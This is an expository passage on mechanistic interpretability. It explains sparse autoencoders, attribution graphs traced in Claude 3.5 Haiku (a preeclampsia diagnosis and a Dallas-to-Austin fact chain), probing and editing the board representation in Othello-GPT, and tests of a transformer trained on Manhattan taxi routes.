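Preeclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy whose main sign is high blood pressure. A doctor who suspects it knows to ask the patient about other symptoms, such as changes in her eyesight. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described such a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model also asked about eyesight, and the researchers traced the steps that led to the question. To do this, they had to find features that represent concepts such as pregnancy and preeclampsia, and then work out how those features affect one another. The case involves the two lower tiers of Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, concepts and the facts that connect them.

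### Separating overlapping features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to separate features that overlap because of superposition. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

Let $x$ be the list of numbers in the stream at one token. The autoencoder has a long list of candidate features, and it computes how active each candidate $i$ is:

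$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned direction and $c_i$ a learned offset, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the active features, each of which contributes a direction $d_i$ of its own, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following sum small on average over many tokens:

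$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. With this term alone, the autoencoder could rebuild $x$ from almost any mix of directions. The rest is a sparsity penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

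A two-dimensional example shows why the penalty leads to few active features. Suppose that $x$ is a step of 10 units to the north-east. A single north-east feature can rebuild it with a penalty of $10\lambda$. A north feature and an east feature can rebuild it equally well, but each has to contribute about 7 units, so their total penalty is about $14\lambda$. If north-east steps are common in the data, the autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss by reserving a feature for them.

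The three autoencoders had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Most of the features that Templeton and colleagues checked in the smallest autoencoder did not closely match any single neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of them, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

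### Three tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The autoencoder produces unlabeled directions. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but the label is a hypothesis they have to test. Templeton and colleagues tested the label "Golden Gate Bridge" in three ways.

One test measured sensitivity, meaning whether the feature responds when the bridge comes up. The team took the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The team calls this a basic check, because it's hard to collect an unbiased sample of what people might write about the bridge.

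To test whether the feature is also specific to the bridge, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 activations from 0 (the feature is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives false confidence, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues accept that weak activations are less specific, but reply that strong ones have the most effect on what the model does. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much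 worse. The label is therefore reasonable when the feature is strongly active, but unreliable when the activation is weak.

The third test, steering, left open whether the bridge feature helps the model get things right. There is better evidence that two features for computer code do help. One responds to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted what a faulty program would have printed without the fault. The other responds to functions that add, including a function that only calls another function that adds. It was among the ten features that contributed most when the model worked out the result of code that used addition. When the researchers turned it up on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returned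 a sum.

### How to build an attribution graph

An autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not what made them active. The causes are hard to trace through MLP layers because each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a sparse set of features in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used these features to trace circuits, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the method for the study of Haiku.

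In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $f^k$ lists the activations of the features at layer $k$, and $W^{k \to l}$ holds the learned weights from those features to layer $l$, the predicted output of MLP layer $l$ is

$$\hat{m}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k \to l} f^{k}.$$

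Training makes $\hat{m}^l$ as close as possible to the real output $m^l$ in all layers at once, again with a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

The researchers then built a stand-in for the model that is valid for one prompt only. They replaced the MLP neurons with transcoder features and added back whatever the transcoder had got wrong as "error nodes", so that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model. They also fixed the attention weights at the values they had when the real model processed the prompt. With these fixed, the direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product,

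$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. The input to a feature is the sum of these effects, and the feature becomes active if the sum exceeds its threshold. With invented numbers, a pregnancy feature with activation 3 and connection strength 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of a disease feature. A blood-pressure feature might add 0.8 and a headache feature 0.1, for a total of 2.4. If the threshold is 1, the disease feature becomes active, and the graph shows how much each symptom contributed.

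Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of every connection and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to one. If $N$ is the resulting table, $N^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $N^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I,$$

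where $I$ is the identity matrix. Nodes with little influence on the output are dropped. By default this leaves about a tenth of the nodes, at the price of about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains. Finally, the researchers read through what remains and group features with similar meanings and roles by hand.

### From the symptoms to the question

The patient in the prompt is 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and blood tests show mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom the doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria", which is protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia.

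The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but Lindsey and colleagues found a group of active features that respond to it, some mostly to the word, others to its symptoms or to any discussion of the condition. In the graph, features for the patient's pregnancy and symptoms feed into this group. Pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure, which makes sense for this disease. The preeclampsia features activate features for further signs of the disease, including vision problems and protein in the urine, and these promote the two answers. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, are also active.

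To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model. Activity in the features for the disease's other symptoms dropped, and the leading answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. If the model had gone from "pregnant" and "ask about" to "visual disturbances" by a route that bypassed the disease, suppressing the disease features should have made little difference. If the suppression had simply broken the model's processing, there would have been no particular reason for the new answer to fit the second most plausible disease.

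Lindsey and colleagues stress that this is one textbook case, and their other medical examples are less clear. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model asked about neck stiffness. The graph contained features for bleeding around the brain, which is a sound reason to ask, but also for meningitis, which was unlikely. For a man with breathlessness, tiredness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain. Its heart-failure features appropriately received input from the swelling and the breathlessness. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also promoted the question, and none of the man's symptoms contributed much to them. Chest pain would help a doctor tell these two conditions apart, but the researchers couldn't establish that the model had asked for that reason.

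The model followed its question about chest pain with a long, orderly rationale. A doctor could not have told from the rationale that this answer had a less clear basis inside the model than the one about preeclampsia.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A simpler example from the same paper shows the links between facts more clearly. The researchers gave Haiku "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or used a stored, direct association between the two cities.

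The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these two groups together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the features that promote "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut. It differs somewhat from the shortcut of the planted actors' names, because Austin is the correct answer here, but it leaves out the reason why. A model that relied on it alone might also say "Austin" in response to other questions about Dallas.

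The researchers suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the California features. In the original prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

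This swap provides evidence that the bridge experiment lacked. The model gave the right capital for the state that the researchers had put in, rather than just talking about California, which suggests that the later steps take a state as input and work for more than one state. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the direct association was presumably still promoting "Austin", but too weakly to determine the answer. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, though some required stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a process that takes a state as input.

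The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes when the model runs without intervention. Parallel routes are common in this model, which also adds 36 and 59 by several methods at once.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes from a biased sample, and say even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The preeclampsia graph is therefore good evidence that Haiku can connect symptoms to a disease and the disease to other symptoms, but very weak evidence about how often it does.

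Some of the gap comes from reconstruction error, which was 21.7 per cent for the largest Haiku transcoder. Error nodes affect other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. In the worst cases, they dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out what led Haiku to refuse a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

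The method also leaves attention unexplained, because it fixes the attention weights in advance. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with three options. In the graph, the model answers "B" because of a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as correct, but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the method is weakest on the kind of test that produces the headline scores.

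The graphs also omit inactive features unless a researcher already suspects which ones matter and adds them. This matters because doctors reach many diagnoses by ruling out alternatives, and a model might do something similar by keeping the features for a disease inactive.

A transcoder can predict a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in a single early layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide steps the model takes. Georg Lange and colleagues argued in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training pushes cross-layer transcoders toward unfaithful circuits. This could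 affect the Dallas example, because the transcoder may have compressed a longer chain in the model into a direct connection in the graph.

The main safeguard is intervening in the real model. In general tests of the method, the graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences a later one had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the earlier feature. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after an intervention and much worse many layers later. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the researchers hold part of the network fixed during an intervention, and the effects within that part can't differ from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, such as the change to "decreased appetite".

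### Whether the features belong to the model

All of this assumes that the features are units the model itself uses. One reason to doubt this is that features split. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided them even more finely. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. This may happen because, as in the north-east example, when two things regularly occur together, training favors one combined feature over two separate ones, whether or not the model combines them.

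The researchers deal with splitting by grouping features by hand, so the preeclampsia "feature" is really a group of features. The suppression test shows that the group as a whole matters, but not that Haiku has a single concept of preeclampsia. The group could instead be a set of overlapping states that a person judged to belong together. Another problem, listed in Barez and colleagues' survey, is that autoencoders can find different features when training starts from different random values.

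Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which left networks that can't do anything useful with language. They trained autoencoders on these networks, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and measured how well one could predict from a description alone which words activate the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

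The text itself may explain this, because any particular word is rare and a random network still turns different words into different patterns. An autoencoder can therefore find a clear feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation. It fits their finding that features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features from the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

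That difference is a good defense of using the features in this section as evidence. A random network could easily yield a feature for the word "bridge", but is unlikely to yield one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Greek, in Korean and in photographs. The preeclampsia features were active even though the word was not in the prompt. Features are not evidence of understanding merely because they are readable, but they are some evidence when they connect very different signs of the same thing.

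A second challenge is harder to answer because it extends to interventions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on two small open models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether researchers can use features to edit one fact in a model without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because one kind of constrained autoencoder could still move its directions some way from their random start. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was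 originally at right angles to it, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, to see how many an autoencoder would find. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. The best design found 43 per cent. Almost all the features found were common. If the same is true of language models, these tools will do worst on rare diseases, where doctors have most reason to consult a model but little experience to check its answers against.

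### Tracing in 2026

Anthropic has released an open-source library for circuit tracing, and other groups have adapted the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models that process images together with text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit from each graph. This version of the method could eventually help with medical scans, where models have scored well without seeing the images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to reason at length and traces only the computation that differs between them.

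The preeclampsia study would be harder in practice to repeat on a reasoning model. An attribution graph explains one token of output, and Haiku answered straight away. A model that writes several pages before it names a disease would require a graph for every step that mattered, and someone would have to read them all. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tries to reduce that work by having language models group and label the features. The method produces useful labels, but the paper tests it on only one model and 15 existing graphs, and the grouping ignores where in the network a feature sits and how features influence one another.

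## The board inside a network that plays Othello

A model can store the capital of Texas because it doesn't change, but the position in a board game changes with every move. A model given only the moves has to work out the position each time. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, investigated whether a small transformer does this for Othello.

Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

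The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It received no rules and no picture of the board, and the tokens did not indicate which squares are adjacent, such as C4 and C5.

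The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time on new games, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained a second network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, and the second network's error rate on games from that quarter was 0.02 per cent. It can't have memorised those games, although some of their positions also arise in games that open differently. But it might still have relied on surface patterns, such as which squares tend to become playable after which moves.

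### How to read a board from activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to recover the board from the network's activations. They ran the network on many unfinished games and saved the 512 numbers in the residual stream at the latest move, separately for each layer. An ordinary program can replay each game and label every square as black, white or empty. A probe learns to predict these labels from the saved numbers while the network's weights stay fixed. The researchers then tested the probe on examples they had held back.

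A linear probe computes a score for each possible state of a square,

$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. The product $w \cdot x$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so the score measures how far the activations point in the direction $w$. The probe computes three scores, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the highest. A non-linear probe has a layer of its own between the activations and the scores, which lets it combine pieces of information that the network holds separately.

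The linear probes misjudged at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, while the best non-linear probe misjudged only 1.7 per cent. However, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a non-linear probe might compute the board rather than read it from the activations. In the extreme case, the activations would contain only a list of the moves, and the probe would have learned the rules of Othello.

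One control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes misjudged about 26 per cent of squares on such a network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time, so even a random network passes on some information about the moves that a probe can use. On the trained network the error was 1.7 per cent, and because the probes were of the same kind, the improvement must come from what the network learned in training.

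John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a different control in 2019, for probes of language models. In their control tasks, each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, such as parts of speech, its success is weak evidence that the model represents the real ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control. Linear probes can memorise less than more complex ones, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

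### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work on Othello-GPT when discs are labelled relative to the player about to move. They labelled that player's discs "mine" and the opponent's "yours", instead of black or white, and the probes' accuracy at the best layer rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

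A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activations contain only $m$ and $t$, and a linear probe computes the score $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

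$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0,$$

and adding these gives $b > 0$. The two white cases give $b < 0$ in the same way, so no linear probe can get all four right. A non-linear probe can combine $m$ with $t$, which would explain why only the non-linear probes had found the colours.

With hindsight, the network's coding makes sense, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

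Even a high score can be less impressive than it looks if simple facts about the input already predict most of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimated how well one can predict the board from a record of who placed a disc where, ignoring every change of colour. This gives a floor of about 80 per cent. If $A$ is a probe's accuracy and $F$ the floor, the probe closes the following share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score:

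$$U = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}.$$

Garg trained new probes on Othello-GPT and calculated the shares from unrounded figures.

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe for colours does worse than a record of placements, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of discs changing colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is good evidence that it does. Garg notes that using rules of thumb to guess some of the colour changes would raise the floor and reduce the shares.

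### Editing the board

Li and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board to show that the network uses it. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped discs along another line. The researchers changed the network's representation of such a disc but not the list of moves the network was given. If the network predicted moves from the list without using this representation, the edit should have made no systematic difference to its predictions.

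They made the edit by adjusting the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe gave the new state for the chosen square. Then they let the network finish its computation. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors, judged by the edited board, was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it.

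In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are the best evidence against explaining the network's predictions by surface patterns, because no game in the training data could have led to such a board. The network must have some general way of computing the legal moves from a board.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same with simple addition. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the direction for "mine" to the stream at every layer,

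$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the direction for the new state of that square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left only 0.02. The success of such a crude edit is also evidence that the linear probes found directions the network uses, rather than computing the board themselves.

An edit at a single layer often fails because later layers still use unedited information and can restore the original disc. Hazineh and Zhang found that even a network with one layer and one attention head encodes the board linearly. But in the networks they studied, the encoded board affected the predictions only at certain layers and certain stages of the game.

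### The jet-stream objection

Beckmann and Queloz discuss the sceptical argument that a probe might recover the board from a network that doesn't represent it. By analogy, a climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but someone who knows what they look like could identify them in the winds that the model simulates. We wouldn't conclude from this that the climate model understands jet streams.

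One reply is that the network represents the board in a simple, linear form. Each state of each square has its own direction, so reading the board doesn't require a powerful probe, and any later neuron can pick up a square's state with a weighted sum. This makes the board available to the rest of the network, but doesn't show that anything uses it. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on the choice of labels, as the colours showed. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. We could call this a non-linear representation of the distance or a linear representation of its square.

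Another reply is that the directions are arranged like a board. Li and colleagues reduced their probes' directions to three dimensions and saw a rough grid in which neighbouring squares lay close together. Beckmann and Queloz repeated this with linear probes in two dimensions and got a clearer grid. This is the weakest of the replies. Probes of a random network also produced a jumbled grid, so part of the pattern may come from the method. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement, and on Shea's account an unused correspondence doesn't count as representation.

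The best reply to the analogy is that editing the board inside Othello-GPT changes the moves it predicts. That isn't enough on its own, because shifting the winds in a climate model to move a jet stream would change its forecast too. The climate model calculates from the wind at each point, rather than from the jet stream, which is our summary of many such winds. By contrast, if Othello-GPT represents the board, some of its later components should respond to the states of particular squares and use them to pick out legal moves.

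### Many local rules

Jennifer Lin and colleagues found such components in 2024, but they were less tidy than the rules of Othello. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from that work. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the disc on A4 may have trapped those on B4 and C4. But the rule doesn't depend on their colours. If the move trapped discs in the column, the row may not have changed, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

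Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably computes the state of the board with many independent rules like this one, each covering a small area. They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a branching series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the layer they call layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest either follow more complicated rules or take part in computations that don't break down into rules about a few squares.

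They then tested the trees by ablation. According to some trees, a neuron responds when a particular square is playable because of discs along a particular line, such as a diagonal. Switching off the neurons for that diagonal should make the network less likely to predict the square when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when a row does. The square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the diagonal-type cases and 8 per cent of the control cases. These figures leave out the 12 playable squares around the centre, where the method worked less well. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, and this is a better answer to the jet-stream objection than the grid is. But in most cases the square kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising the move.

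A person needs only one rule about trapping discs. That rule becomes 960 patterns if it is spelled out separately for every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs, and a layer with 2,048 neurons could give each pattern its own neuron. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but it has no built-in way to do this for every square of the board. A comment on Lin and colleagues' post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggests that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this design allows.

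Such a collection is far more compact than a list of games and works on boards that no game can reach, but it is less unified than the rule a person would state. Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often understand something about their subject, but in many locally reliable pieces rather than through a few general principles.

### The last moves of the game

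The network seems to rely less on its internal board as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the network's top predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the probes, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and each is more likely to be playable, so simpler cues may be enough to predict the legal moves.

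The probes also became less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network uses the board less because simpler cues are available, or relies on those cues because it has difficulty computing the board. But the network still uses the board to some extent at that stage. When they edited discs after the thirtieth move, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

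Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. It stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1 per cent by move 58. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01 per cent does not reflect this because it counts only the most probable move. A program that chose moves at random according to the network's probabilities would break the rules noticeably more often than one that always played the most probable move.

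### Changed rules and larger models

If the network represents the board rather than patterns in the tokens, its representation should survive a change of notation. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on two versions of Othello that had the same rules but different notation, made by scrambling which token stood for which square. The probe directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. A suitable rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, whereas such a rotation raises the similarity of random directions to at most 0.68.

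The researchers then gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through. The network then predicted the right moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly, unless they applied the rotation at the last layer. It had evidently organised the board the same way for both notations.

Chawla and colleagues also mixed ordinary Othello with games under different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probe directions from ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing that game's board as directions from the game itself. The network therefore used largely the same representation of squares for both games, even though the same moves lead to different positions.

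In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the original findings to newer and larger language models trained on Othello moves. Beckmann and Queloz report that these models formed very similar representations of the board despite their different designs, which makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of Othello-GPT. But Othello is a small world with exact rules and no hidden information, so success there is limited evidence that a model can keep track of events in an ordinary text.

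The training data seem to matter more than the design. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 games played by people, mostly in championships, setting aside a fifth for testing. Its top prediction was illegal 5 per cent of the time, and the best non-linear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. When the researchers edited one square at a time, they found that the predictions of the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network's predictions also depended on many others.

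Beckmann and Queloz see this broader pattern as a sign that the championship network takes in the board as a connected whole, as good players do. But the pattern could also arise if irrelevant squares influenced the network's predictions, and there is some reason to suspect that they do. Using a test based only on outputs, which they also applied to taxi routes, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

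## The street map inside a network trained on taxi routes

Othello-GPT did well both when researchers looked inside it and when they tested its outputs, but the two kinds of evidence conflicted for a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the network's outputs and concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map that it sometimes fails to use correctly.

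### Taxi rides as lists of turns

New York's taxi commission publishes where rides start and end. Vafa and colleagues matched these points to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a link from one intersection to the next. The records don't show the routes the taxis took, so a program generated them. Each training example lists the origin, the destination, a compass direction (such as "N" or "SW") for every street taken, and an end marker. The networks received no map or coordinates.

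The researchers made three sets of routes and trained a transformer with GPT-2's design on each. The first set has 2.9 million shortest paths. The second has 31 million paths that are shortest after street lengths are randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third has 91 million random walks. The shortest-path network has 89 million weights, and the traffic and random-walk networks have 1.5 billion each.

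All three networks did well by the usual measures. For new pairs of origin and destination, at least 96 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. Their top prediction for the next move was legal about 99 per cent of the time or more. Linear probes like those for the Othello board identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy.

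### Two routes to one intersection

A program can get nearly every next move right without keeping track of anything. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its move is illegal only if the chosen column is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

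Exposing such a program requires looking further ahead. Suppose a town has eight intersections in two rows. A, B, C and D run from west to east in the northern row, E, F, G and H lie directly south of them, and two-way streets connect neighbours. A taxi that leaves A reaches F whether it goes east, then south, or south, then east. The same moves are legal from F either way, so a network that keeps track of position should accept the same continuations after both routes. If it accepts "east, north" after one route and rejects it after the other, it has made a compression error.

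The distinction test compares routes to different intersections. One move east from A leads to B, and two lead to C. B and C both allow moves west, east and south, so the next move alone can't distinguish them. But "east, east" is legal from B and illegal from C, because C is only one street from the edge of town. "South, east, east" and "east, south, east" also distinguish B from C, at the last move. If a network accepts two of these three continuations after the route to B and rejects them after the route to C, its recall is two thirds. If it also distinguishes B from C by two continuations that are legal from both, only two of its four distinctions are correct, so its precision is one half.

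The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory, under which two states of a system are the same exactly when they allow the same continuations. A language model gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its moves had a probability above 1 per cent. Both routes in a compression pair had the same destination, because a ride may end only there. The team drew 30 complete continuations from the network after one route and checked them after the other. The pair failed if any move was rejected, and the compression score is essentially the share of pairs that passed.

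They also tested how the networks handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with the legal move it rated least likely, making sure the taxi could still reach its destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Distinction precision | Valid routes, 10% forced moves | Valid routes, 75% forced moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 6% | 0% |
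| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk network distinguishes intersections almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes to the same intersection differently. It scores 100 per cent on this compression test when only the next move is compared, so the disagreements appear only in longer continuations.

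### The map that the routes imply

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program drew the true streets wherever a route was valid. When a route made an illegal move, the program added a false street, choosing the end point that made as much of the remaining route legal as possible. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would need bridges to pass over others.

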